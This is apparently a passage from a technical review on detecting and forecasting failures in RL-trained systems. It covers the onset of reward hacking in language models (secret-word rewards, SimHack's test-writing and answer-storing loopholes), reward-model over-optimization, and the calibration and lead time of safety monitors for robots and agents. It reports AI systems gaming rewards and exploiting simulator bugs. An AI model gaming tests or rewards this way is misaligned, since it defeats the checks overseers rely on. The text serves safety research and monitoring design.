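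More recent experiments on language models suggest that signs of a sudden shift can appear shortly beforehand. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), researchers secretly rewarded a small model for using the word "silver" in unrelated writing. The word was almost absent at first, then spread to half of the responses over about 20 training steps and soon took over, so tracking how often it appeared would have given some warning.

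Prime Intellect also reports that the variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of the takeover. This adds no information beyond the count, because an event with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is always highest when p is 50%.

Developers rarely know which word to count, but hacking can have side effects that are easier to notice. When the secret word was "Tuesday" and the task was to write about an ancient forest, the model began telling a different kind of story, and the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points. But rewarding "copper" caused almost no side effects, because copper fits easily into such stories.

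### How far the policy has moved from its starting point

Many language models learn from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Training a policy too hard against this imperfect substitute for human judgement is called over-optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels, trained policies against those smaller models, and scored the policies with the gold model.

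They tracked how far each policy had moved from its starting point using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the current and original policies give to an answer y. With d = √KL, the gold score under RL followed

R = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the gold score rises to 1.79 at d = 4.5, drops to 1.35 at d = 8 and is back to zero at about d = 12.2. The score from the smaller reward model keeps rising throughout.

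Developers can calculate the distance d without human judgements, which makes it attractive as an indicator, but they also need to know where the peak is. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights peaked at almost the same distance, so developers might be able to use a small policy to locate the peak for a larger one. The peak distance does not carry over between training methods, because picking the best of many sampled answers reaches its peak at a much shorter distance than RL. Gao and colleagues also warn that their formula may fail for policies that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

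*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula also fits methods with no separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives that the safe distance, measured as the largest useful KL, grows only with the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would therefore roughly double it. The paper's experiments supported the predicted effect of more data, but they used answers selected or reweighted from a fixed model instead of running RL.

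If developers can run regular independent evaluations, they can look for the peak directly. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a rule that stops a training run based on a separate evaluation score. In a simulated mix of healthy and over-optimized runs, 98% of the runs it flagged were over-optimized, and it stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Simpler rules either stopped far too many healthy runs or caught only about half as many over-optimized ones. Nobody has yet reported a test of EvalStop on real training runs.

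### Learning from the failures of earlier checkpoints

Early checkpoints can also reveal which situations are dangerous for the finished policy. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used them to find failures that ordinary tests would miss. One of their systems was a simulated humanoid trained by RL to stand. A typical final policy fell once in 110,000 trials, so a test of 10,000 trials would have a 91% chance of showing no falls.

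Earlier versions of the humanoid fell much more often than the final one. Uesato and colleagues trained a network on those falls to predict the chance of failure from the starting posture and the stage of training. To test the final policy, they sampled many starting postures, ran the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the humanoid fell. Finding a fall typically took 33 trials instead of 110,000. For a simulated racing car, finding a crash took 5 trials instead of 1,000.

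The predictor can also speed up estimates of the overall failure rate. Testers choose risky starting situations more often than they would occur naturally, then correct for this. If they choose a certain posture 50 times as often as it would occur naturally, each fall from it counts as one fiftieth of a fall. Estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, took 15,000 trials instead of 510,000. Like a safety critic's estimates, the predicted probabilities can be far too high and still be useful, as long as they rank the situations correctly.

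This approach depends on the final policy failing in ways that resemble its earlier failures. That is plausible for falls and crashes, which become rarer as a policy improves, but not for the motorway policy, which learned to block the side road. The smaller networks never learned to do this, so their failures would not reveal it. Developers therefore need earlier failures to find what the policy still does badly, and a separate outcome measure to detect new behaviour like this.

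EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes an attempt to detect cheating in language models while it is still rare and developing. The researchers trained a model on examples of cheating, without RL, and saved checkpoints. They started the model's reasoning with words that tend to lead to cheating, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write those words on its own. At the first checkpoint, they estimated a cheating rate of 3 in a billion, when the true rate was about 3 in 10,000. The estimate was too low mainly because early cheating usually came from ordinary reasoning that didn't mention a trick.

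The trend in these estimates was more useful than their level. After a few checkpoints, the trend perfectly separated the six cases where cheating later became common from the ten where it did not. But most of the ten came from a model that had never trained on cheating, which made the test easy.

### Predicting when hacking will take over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict, before a training run begins, when reward hacking will occur. They trained language models by RL to solve programming problems and deliberately left a loophole in the reward. In one version, the model could write its own tests and earn full reward for passing them. In the other, it could store the answers to the examples shown in the problem. A program labelled every attempt as correct, hacking or other.

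The onset of hacking, t₅₀, is the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts hack. If a run never reaches half, its onset is set to the last step. The data cover 325 runs and 33 recipes. A recipe consists of the starting model, the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem and the learning rate, which controls the size of each update.

SimHack ignores the network's weights and tracks only how often each kind of behaviour occurs:

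1. For each problem, it starts with the measured shares of correct, hacking and other attempts before RL.
2. It draws a random batch of attempts from these shares, following the recipe.
3. It updates the shares according to which attempts the reward would reinforce.
4. It repeats this until the end of the run and notes the onset.

In simplified form, the update is

new shares ∝ α × old shares + β.

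The factor α strengthens or weakens existing behaviour, while β adds new behaviour, including hacking that spreads from other problems. Both depend on the batch, and SimHack learns this dependence from a few real runs. Suppose the shares on one problem are 0.20 correct, 0.10 hacking and 0.70 other. If α is 1.1, 1.5 and 0.9 for the three behaviours and β adds 0.02 to hacking, the results are 0.22, 0.17 and 0.63. Dividing each by their sum gives a new hacking share of 0.167.

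Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights, all with the same recipe. They then used it to predict the onset for eight recipes using a model with 4 billion weights, simulating each one 100 times. For comparison, they also predicted the onset from five real runs of each recipe. They tested both methods against another five real runs.

| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
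|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss for early onsets (lower is better) | 0.079 | 0.083 |

A simulation can estimate the onset more accurately than real runs of the same recipe. The onset varies from run to run, so the median of five runs is a noisy estimate, while SimHack can average over many simulations. SimHack's ten small runs also take less computing time than three runs of the larger model.

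One of the eight recipes had zero error under both methods, probably because hacking never reached 50% and every run was given the same default onset. Excluding that recipe, SimHack still has the lower average error, at 12.9% compared with 26.9% for the other method.

The two methods are nearly tied on the last row of the table, which matters most for safety. That row concerns the step by which hacking has taken over in a fifth of the runs, and a cautious team would treat that step as its deadline.

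Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to choose four new orderings of the problems. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these than with four ordinary orderings. Two of the ordinary orderings put easy or hack-prone problems first, so the gain over a random order could be smaller.

### Why the initial hacking rate is a poor guide

The most useful finding for anyone choosing a simple indicator is that the hacking rate before RL does not determine the onset of hacking (Deng et al.). A model that hacked more often at the start could take longer to reach a 50% hacking rate than one that hacked less. The same starting model could also reach 50% at very different times under different training recipes.

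The number of attempts per problem helps explain this. If 1% of attempts are hacks, a batch of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of including at least one hack for RL to reinforce, while a batch of 64 has a 47% chance. Hacks also compete with correct answers, and some spread to other problems more easily than others. In the version with visible examples, blatantly storing the answers was rare at first but eventually became dominant.

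Prime Intellect's results seem to contradict this. In its forest-story task, the initial frequency of the secretly rewarded word largely predicted how fast the word took over:

| Word | Stories with the word before RL | Steps until half had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

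The two findings are compatible because the recipe was the same for all six words. When Prime Intellect kept the word and the prompt the same but changed how it scored the visible task, the time to 50% ranged from 38 to 77 steps. Hacking took over fastest when the visible task was almost impossible, since the secret word was then the only easy way to earn more reward.

A low initial rate is therefore not evidence that a run is safe. Even "Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when the experiment ended at step 100. The initial rate can help developers decide which of several known loopholes to close first in a given recipe. If they change the recipe, they can't assume the old rate still implies the same amount of time.

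### What SimHack needs to know in advance

SimHack can predict only the kinds of hacking that its labels cover. Deng and colleagues knew both loopholes and had hidden tests thorough enough to separate correct programs from hacks. A new trick that passed those tests would count as correct. SimHack also needs real runs in which the hack occurs, on problems from the same pool.

Both models were small and from the Qwen3 family. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models were slow to learn to hack and were less likely than GPT-OSS models to generalize hacking to new coding problems. SimHack depends on how hacking spreads between problems, so developers would need to refit and retest it for another model family.

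The 50% threshold is also late for a safety alarm, since half of the attempts are already hacks by then. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) instead counts a model as hacking once its hacks outnumber its correct answers, so a model with 30% hacks and 20% correct answers meets that definition but not SimHack's. Whichever definition developers choose, SimHack's forecast is useful mainly because it comes before the run starts.

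### What carries over to physical controllers

The need for a separate outcome measure carries over most clearly, since Pan and colleagues found the problem in simulated traffic. Theory also gives a reason to expect it elsewhere. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a shape with flat faces, and training moves the policy through it towards higher measured reward. As Aouad and colleagues summarize the result, the measured and intended rewards diverge when the policy reaches a face along which raising one lowers the other. On the motorway, this would happen when smoother joining can no longer raise the average speed and only blocking the side road can.

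The delivery vehicle's reward could hide a similar problem. It subtracts 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. Suppose that further training cuts collisions from 10% of missions to 4%, which adds 0.6 to the average reward, but raises the average time in unsafe zones from 16 steps to 21, which subtracts 0.5. The average reward rises by 0.1, even though the average mission now exceeds the 20-step limit. Anyone checking the separate log that Imrie and colleagues recommend would see this at once.

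Learning from earlier failures also looks promising for physical systems, since Uesato and colleagues tested it on simulated driving and balance. They drew test situations from the same range as in training, so the method would not show how the vehicle behaves at a site with a different layout.

Nobody has yet shown that a method like SimHack can predict the onset of reward hacking in a robot or vehicle. Engineers could try treating each starting layout as a "problem" and labelling each mission as a proper success, a hack or a failure. The labels would be harder to define than in programming, where hidden tests can check the answer. For example, driving everywhere in reverse counts as a hack only if someone has ruled it out.

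The policy may also exploit errors in the simulator. Some of Pan and colleagues' Atari agents were rewarded for surviving without shooting, and they found a bug that froze their plane at the start of the level. The game score would expose that trick, but a second measure doesn't help if the same error affects it. If the simulated brakes are too strong, for example, both the reward and the collision count will look better than they should. Developers would have to test some checkpoints on the real vehicle, under controlled conditions, to detect such an error.

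## Testing whether an indicator warns in time, and setting the alarm

Before developers rely on an indicator, they can ask four questions about it, whether it comes from a distance sensor, a probe or a training log:

1. Does it score failing runs higher than safe ones?
2. Does the alarm come while there is still time to act?
3. How many safe runs does it interrupt?
4. Does it beat a rule that requires no skill, such as counting steps?

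AUROC answers only the first question, and an indicator can do well on it while failing the other three.

### Measuring lead time to the right moment

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, tested an alarm on simulated controllers trained by RL. Their monitor groups situations in which the controller assigns similar values to its actions. From the groups that a run has visited so far, it estimates the probability of a safety violation, with a 95% confidence interval. An operator can raise the alarm as soon as the upper end of the interval reaches 50%, or wait until the lower end does. The table compares the two rules over 1,000 runs of each task:

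| Task | Alarm rule | False alarms | Average steps left before the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Upper end | 11 | 104 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Lower end | 0 | 83 |
| Highway driving | Upper end | 46 | 3.1 |
| Highway driving | Lower end | 38 | 3.0 |

With the upper-end rule, the monitor caught all 99 violations in pole balancing but only 40 of 59 in highway driving. Waiting for the lower end eliminated the false alarms in pole balancing but shortened the warning by about 21 steps.

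The last column measures the time to the violation, which is longer than the lead time. Suppose the delivery vehicle is heading for a pillar at 2 metres per second, and the alarm comes 0.8 seconds before the crash. Braking at 2 metres per second squared takes 1 metre, so the vehicle must start braking at least 0.5 seconds before it would hit the pillar. The lead time is therefore 0.3 seconds, and the alarm comes too late if the brakes take 0.4 seconds to respond.

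Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026), in *PREFAIL*, found this deadline for a robot arm that carries an object on a flat plate at full speed. Like Haider and colleagues, they replayed the runs in which the object fell and stopped the arm before the drop. But they first stopped it halfway to the drop, then tried a later stop if the object stayed on and an earlier one if it didn't, halving the interval each time. For a drop at step 100, this takes about seven replays. They did this in simulation and, by repeating the movement, on a real arm.

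This search assumes that if a late stop works, every earlier stop would have worked too. That is plausible for a sliding object but not for every kind of response. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) closely examined 20 failures of a simulated robot arm, and in eight of them the chance of recovery rose and fell during the run. The study therefore tested every saved point instead of searching by halves.

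The arm's policy was a vision-language-action model, like those that SAFE monitors. The team restarted each failed run from points eight steps apart, several times per point, with small random disturbances. They tested two responses, letting the policy continue and running a fixed recovery script. The script paused the arm, released anything it was holding, pulled the arm back and then returned control to the policy. They counted a point as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%.

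Of 66 failures, 14 had a point from which the attempt could still succeed if the policy carried on, and 33 had one with the script. In 32 failures, neither response worked from any point, so no alarm could have rescued the attempt with either one. The last recoverable point was typically step 44 of 220 without the script and step 64 with it. A simple monitor that counts the steps since the arm last made progress raised its alarm at step 133 on average.

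The deadline therefore depends on both the failure and the planned response, and improving the response can add more time than improving the monitor. But the same script made fewer failures recoverable when the team tested it on deliberately weakened policies. Anyone who reports a lead time should state which response they assumed.

Late alarms don't prove that a monitor is bad. An alarm at a random moment would also have been late in about 73% of the recoverable failures, because the chance to recover often ended early.

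### The unit of a false-alarm rate

A monitor that makes 50 decisions a second can have a tiny error rate and still raise an alarm every minute. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFall*, trained a network to predict when a walking humanoid robot is about to fall, so that a second controller, trained by RL, can soften the landing. They labelled the last part of each simulated fall as "falling" and found that a longer labelled period gave earlier alarms but more false ones:

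| Period labelled as falling | Stable moments misread | Misreadings per hour | Time from alarm to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 0.1 seconds | 0.04% | 72 | 0.29 s |
| Last 0.2 seconds | 0.06% | 108 | 0.41 s |
| Last 0.4 seconds | 0.16% | 288 | 0.70 s |
| Last third of the run | 4.1% | 7,380 | 1.22 s |

The hourly figures are based on 180,000 decisions an hour. They overstate the number of separate alarms, because misreadings tend to come in groups, and the stable moments came from runs the team had deliberately disturbed. When the team pushed the real robot, the predictor raised no false alarms. Still, an operator who reads "0.06%" as the share of walks interrupted would be badly misled.

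The same problem affects thresholds. Prashant and colleagues calibrated their novelty detector on single transitions. If a detector flags 1% of safe steps and the steps are independent, 87% of safe 200-step runs will have at least one false alarm. Operators usually care about interrupted runs, so the rates below are per run.

### When failures are rare, most alarms are false

Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 missions would end in a collision. An alarm that catches 90% of them gives nine true alarms. If it also interrupts 5% of the other 9,990 missions, it gives about 500 false ones, so only 1.8% of its alarms are real. In general,

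share of real alarms = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f),

where p is the share of missions that would fail, s the share of failures caught and f the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| 0.5% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 0.09% | 9 | 9 | 50% |

Tests usually include many failures, which can hide how often alarms would be false when failures are rare. In the highway simulation of Zolfagharian and colleagues, 59 of 1,000 runs ended in a violation, and 40 of the monitor's 86 alarms (47%) were real. If only one run in 1,000 ended in a violation and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, about 1.4% of its alarms would be real.

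False alarms are just as serious a problem for language-model agents. When Naagarajan and Streif's activation-based detector is set so that it wrongly flags 10% of successful runs, 25% of its alarms would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% would be correct if 1% failed. They recommend using the detector to decide which runs a person should review first.

An alarm's test results also depend on which safe runs the test includes. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, and with attacks in 2% of runs, 7.6% of its alerts were real. That share would have been 11.7% if all the harmless runs had been ordinary ones, and 3.9% if all of them had been hard to tell from attacks. For the delivery vehicle, a test will make the alarm look better than it is if it leaves out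 the hard cases, which are safe missions that pass close to an obstacle.

Requiring two signals to agree can reduce false alarms. Suppose two independent detectors each catch 90% of collisions and interrupt 5% of safe missions. With 10 collisions and about 10,000 safe missions, requiring both detectors to agree would give an average of 8.1 true alarms and 25 false ones, so 24% of alarms would be real. But detectors that use the same camera are unlikely to be independent. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) tested this approach with FIPER, the robot monitor that combines novelty with uncertainty about actions. Requiring both signals still caught 91% of failures and raised false alarms on many fewer successful runs than accepting either signal did. Accepting either gave earlier alarms and missed fewer failures, and the paper suggests it for robots that could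 injure people.

### How many false alarms are worth it

Nine prevented collisions may justify 500 unnecessary stops if each takes a minute, but not if each blocks a motorway. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues worked out the break-even point for their robot arm, assuming each alarm stops the attempt and resets the task. They counted a typical successful run as a tenth of a reset.

In every 100 runs, about 14 failed, and the progress monitor caught 12 of them. Each catch saved 87 steps, equivalent to 0.09 resets, for a total of about 1.1 resets. A false alarm wasted about 1.24 resets, because the arm had to reset and restart a task it would have completed. The savings could therefore offset less than one false alarm per 100 runs, or 1.01% of the successful runs. The monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%, so the robot would have done better without it. Even a detector that recognized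 every failure at the first step would break even at a rate of only about 3%.

This calculation counts only lost time. If each caught failure also avoided damage worth one reset, the break-even rate would rise to about 11%, and the same monitor would be worth using, provided its alarms came before the damage. The result also depends on how often the policy fails. On a weakened policy that failed in 34% of runs, another monitor, modelled on SAFE, slightly reduced the total cost.

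### Setting the threshold from safe runs

Once developers have chosen an acceptable false-alarm rate a, conformal calibration turns it into a threshold. The method works with any score and doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve:

1. Collect n safe runs that the monitor did not learn from, and note the highest score in each.
2. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest.
3. Set the threshold at the score with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
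4. In use, raise an alarm when a run's score exceeds the threshold.

With 19 safe runs and a = 10%, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the second-highest score. If the next safe run is like the first 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. Two of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 10%.

A 10% false-alarm rate requires at least nine safe runs, and with nine the threshold is the highest score. With five runs, the rule would set the threshold at the sixth-lowest score, which doesn't exist. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, had only five calibration runs in their recordings of real robot arms, so they set the target at 50% and reported no false-alarm rate for the real robots. A 1% rate requires 99 safe runs, and the 0.09% rate needed to make half of the collision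 alarms real requires about 1,100.

The promised rate is an average over all the sets of safe runs that the developers might have collected. Any one set may be unlucky, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains. With nine runs, there is a 39% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 10%, and a 13% chance that it is above 20%. These figures come from the exact distribution that *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives. The standard deviation of the true rate is roughly

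√( a(1 − a) / (n + 2) ),

according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). For a = 10%, that is 9 percentage points with 9 runs, 3 with 99 and 1 with 999. About 1,000 runs are therefore enough for most purposes.

More calibration runs don't help if future runs differ from them. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set the monitor modelled on SAFE to a 5% false-alarm rate and moved it to new tasks, the actual rate was 26.5%. They hadn't used the conformal formula, but it also assumes that future runs resemble the calibration runs. Even monitors that keep learning after release may start from a threshold set on calibration runs.

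Runs can also be too similar to count separately. The 481 task variants in the robot study came from only ten basic tasks. When the team allowed for this, the confidence interval for the progress monitor's cost became more than twice as wide. Similarly, 1,000 delivery missions at one loading bay provide good evidence about that bay but very little about other sites.

### Bounding the share of missed failures

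Safe runs cannot reveal how many failures an alarm will miss. That requires failing runs, which a good controller rarely produces.

The conformal method can also set the threshold from failing runs. If developers set it at the lowest score among N failing runs, the next failing run has a 1/(N + 1) chance of scoring lower and going unnoticed. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that this is the smallest miss rate the method can enforce. With the 25 unsafe drone flights used in that paper, it is 3.8%. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar rule, that a miss rate of ε requires about 1/ε failures, and applies it to warnings for drivers and for a robot that grasps objects.

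These guarantees are averages too. Nine failures give an average miss rate of 10%, but with any one set of nine there is a 39% chance that the true rate is higher. A safety case will usually need more confidence than that. If an alarm really missed 10% of failures, its chance of catching 29 in a row would be

0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7%.

If a team tests an alarm on 29 failures and it catches all of them, the team can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 10%. With 28 failures, an alarm that misses 10% would still have a 5.2% chance of catching them all, which is just above the 5% limit. If the alarm misses one failure, the team needs 46 in total to support the same claim. Showing a miss rate below 1% takes 299 failures, all caught. At one collision per 1,000 missions, collecting even 29 failures would take about 29,000 missions.

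The score for each failing run should be its highest score before the deadline, not before the crash. Otherwise, alarms that came too late will count as successes.

A low miss rate is also not useful without a limit on false alarms, because an alarm that goes off on every run misses no failures. If one of the 29 failures looked almost normal, setting the threshold at its score could interrupt most safe missions. In the drone study, calibrating on safe and unsafe flights together kept the guaranteed miss rate and gave fewer false alarms than calibrating on either kind alone. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that a guarantee for its failure detectors would require data from both successful and failed runs.

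### Using simulated and provoked failures

Few teams will wait for 29 real collisions, so most create failures. Meng and colleagues simulated 81,920 runs of their humanoid with six kinds of disturbance, including pushes, slipping feet, noisy sensors and delayed commands. Each run included one to three of these, in proportions based on what the team had seen on real robots.

Tests that use failures engineers cause on purpose can be biased because the mix of causes may differ from the mix in practice. Suppose an alarm catches 98% of a robot's falls caused by pushes and 60% of those caused by a slowly drifting sensor. In a test with equal numbers of each, it will catch 79% of the falls. If nine out of ten real falls come from sensor drift, it will catch only about 64% of them. Engineers can correct for this if they know how often each cause occurs in practice, but they can't correct for a cause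 that is missing from the test.

The second bias is that created failures may be too obvious or too similar. A hard push changes the robot's motion at once, while a policy that gradually gets into a bad position may not produce any sudden change. In the robot-arm study, all 262 failures ended with the arm running out of time, so they provide no evidence about how well the monitors would predict a collision.

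Created failures are good for finding deadlines and comparing monitors, since a simulator can replay the same run with different responses. They are much weaker evidence of a miss rate. A team's few real failures prove little by themselves, so they are most useful as a check on the created ones. For example, catching five out of five real failures shows with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below 45%.

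### Rules that require no skill

An alarm that passes the first three tests may still owe its results to a trivial rule, the simplest of which is to flag every run. Shangguan and colleagues tested five existing kinds of novelty detector on their fast-moving simulated arm, and detectors of every kind caught all the failures. But the share of alarms that were correct equaled the share of all decisions that were correct, which is possible only if the detectors also flagged every successful run. They typically did so in the first quarter of the movement.

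Counting steps is another, and it had a perfect AUROC in the robot-arm study. Jadhav and colleagues found that elapsed time alone could flag every failure in one set of simulated tasks with a false-alarm rate of 10.1%. When they cut off the comparison at the length of the task's shortest run, as SAFE does, the AUROC for elapsed time dropped to 0.5. A similar limit reduced the progress monitor's AUROC from 0.979 to 0.637. Matching time steps, as OOD-RL-Bench does, serves the same purpose.

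Run length can also affect a test less visibly, because researchers often compare monitors after a fixed share of the run, such as the first 25%, and nobody can identify that point until the run ends. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* by rebuilding a published monitor for language-model agents. The monitor scored 0.630 at the 25% mark but only 0.566 after a fixed number of turns that gave it about as much to read. The run's final length alone scored 0.614.

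Random alarms are too weak a baseline. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues reversed the progress monitor so that it flagged the arms making the most progress, and it still cost less than random alarms in all four test conditions. A fixed time limit was a stronger baseline. Stopping every unfinished run at step 168 cost almost nothing compared with never stopping, and far less than following the progress monitor.

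### Recognizing a hard task instead of a failing run

The least obvious shortcut is to recognize which tasks are hard. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate it with two programming problems from Django, a widely used web framework. A language-model agent tried each problem ten times and solved the first problem nine times and the second once. A predictor that uses no information from the runs could give every attempt at the first problem a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a score of 0.9.

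There are ten failing and ten successful runs, which makes 100 pairs of one failure and one success. AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the failure has the higher score, with ties counting half:

| Failing run | Successful run | Pairs | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem | Easy problem | 81 | Failure scores higher | 81 |
| Easy problem | Easy problem | 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Hard problem | Hard problem | 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
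| Easy problem | Hard problem | 1 | Failure scores lower | 0 |

The total is 90 points out of 100, or an AUROC of 0.90. But every pair of attempts at the same problem is tied, so the AUROC within a task is 0.50. The predictor can help someone choose which problem to give the agent, but not whether to stop a run in progress.

The usual figure, which pools all the runs, combines the two kinds of comparison:

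pooled AUROC = w × AUROC within tasks + (1 − w) × AUROC across tasks,

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task and the same model. In the example, w is 18%. In the large collections of agent runs that the study examined, it was below 0.07%. Over 99.93% of the comparisons behind a pooled AUROC were therefore between different tasks or models, and a monitor's ability to recognize a failing run had almost no effect on the result.

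The largest collection contains 80,036 attempts at software problems by three models. The researchers trained predictors on the first few turns of each run and compared them with one that used only the failure rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem:

| Information used | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within a task |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
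| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Past failure rate, without seeing the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The predictor that used no information from the run scored by far the best on the pooled measure. Early monitors, including published ones and probes of the models' activations, generally reached an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55 within a task. In a second collection, of 67,074 runs by a stronger model, the AUROC within a task stayed at about 0.50 even after 20 turns. The study rules out a strong early signal for the monitors it tested, but not a weak one.

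To find out how accurate a monitor must be, the researchers replayed recorded runs with a fixed budget of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. They simulated monitors of known accuracy that could stop a run after five turns, freeing its remaining tokens for other problems. Stopping runs began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. In a similar replay with a real monitor, stopping runs did not increase the number of problems solved. Using past success rates to choose problems was much more effective, solving up to 3.5 times as many as taking the problems in turn.

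The figures of 0.84 and 0.93 don't apply to a vehicle, because they come from replays in which a missed failure wastes only tokens. A missed collision may injure someone, so a much less accurate alarm could be worth having. Pooled AUROC has the same flaw for vehicles, since an indicator tested on delivery missions at ten sites could score well just by recognizing the two most crowded sites.

Some evidence suggests that robot monitors detect more than task difficulty. Jadhav and colleagues compared only runs of the same task, and a monitor trained before release had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 in simulations with changing conditions. It had an AUROC of 0.62 on recordings of real arms doing the task the monitor had learned. These results are better than guessing but well below the figures pooled across tasks that are often reported for monitors.

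For the delivery vehicle, the test is easy to set up in simulation. Engineers can run many missions from each of several starting positions, with small random differences, and compare failing missions only with safe ones that began at the same position. A position where every mission succeeds or every mission fails allows no such comparison, so engineers need to choose positions that produce both outcomes.

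They should run this test on the finished policy, not on a weaker version whose failures are easier to collect. Across 17 language models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that failures were harder to predict in more capable models. The within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.50 for the two strongest. The models also differed in other ways, so capability may not be the cause. But if RL controllers follow the same pattern, an alarm that works on an early checkpoint may stop working as the policy improves.

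## Keeping an indicator valid once people act on it

Tests show how an alarm performed on past runs, usually ones in which nobody responded to it. Responding to the alarm can cause harm of its own. It also changes the later runs, which engineers need in order to judge whether the alarm still works.

### Planning the response

When staff at Bhopal turned off the refrigeration, they raised the temperature alarm's threshold to suit a warmer tank. At the old threshold, the alarm might have sounded constantly, but it would have correctly indicated that a safety assumption had failed. A similar accident had killed one person at the plant the year before, and according to Leveson, the company did nothing to fix the hazardous operation.

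Leveson wants a named person to check each indicator and follow through if there is a problem. She adds that an independent organization may have to take on this responsibility instead of project managers, who face conflicting pressures. For a learned controller, this suggests that the people inconvenienced by an alarm should not be able to change its threshold on their own.

The planned action also has to leave the system in a safe state. Bragg and Habli call this the fail-safe state in their safety argument, and point out that entering it also carries risks. A self-driving car, for example, might keep control until its speed and the road conditions make it safe to hand over to the driver.

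In one possible plan for the delivery vehicle, a simple backup controller slows the vehicle to walking pace and alerts the site operator when the predicted risk passes the threshold. If the operator doesn't answer within 30 seconds, the backup parks the vehicle in the nearest clear bay. The safety team reviews the recording the next day, and only that team can change the threshold. The backup needs regular tests, as relief valves do.

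### When acting on a good prediction makes things worse

Responding to an alarm can do more harm than good even if the alarm is accurate. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, called a critic, to predict when language-model agents would fail. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per run.

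The table shows the share of tasks that each agent solved. The last column gives the best of four versions of the intervention, so it slightly overstates the critic's performance.

| Task | Agent | No intervention | Best intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from several documents | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| Answering questions from several documents | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% |
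| Answering questions from several documents | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% |
| Simulated household tasks | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Simulated household tasks | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| Simulated household tasks | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% |

Interventions rescue some runs that would have failed and disrupt others that would have succeeded. If p is the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it disrupts, then

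change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d.

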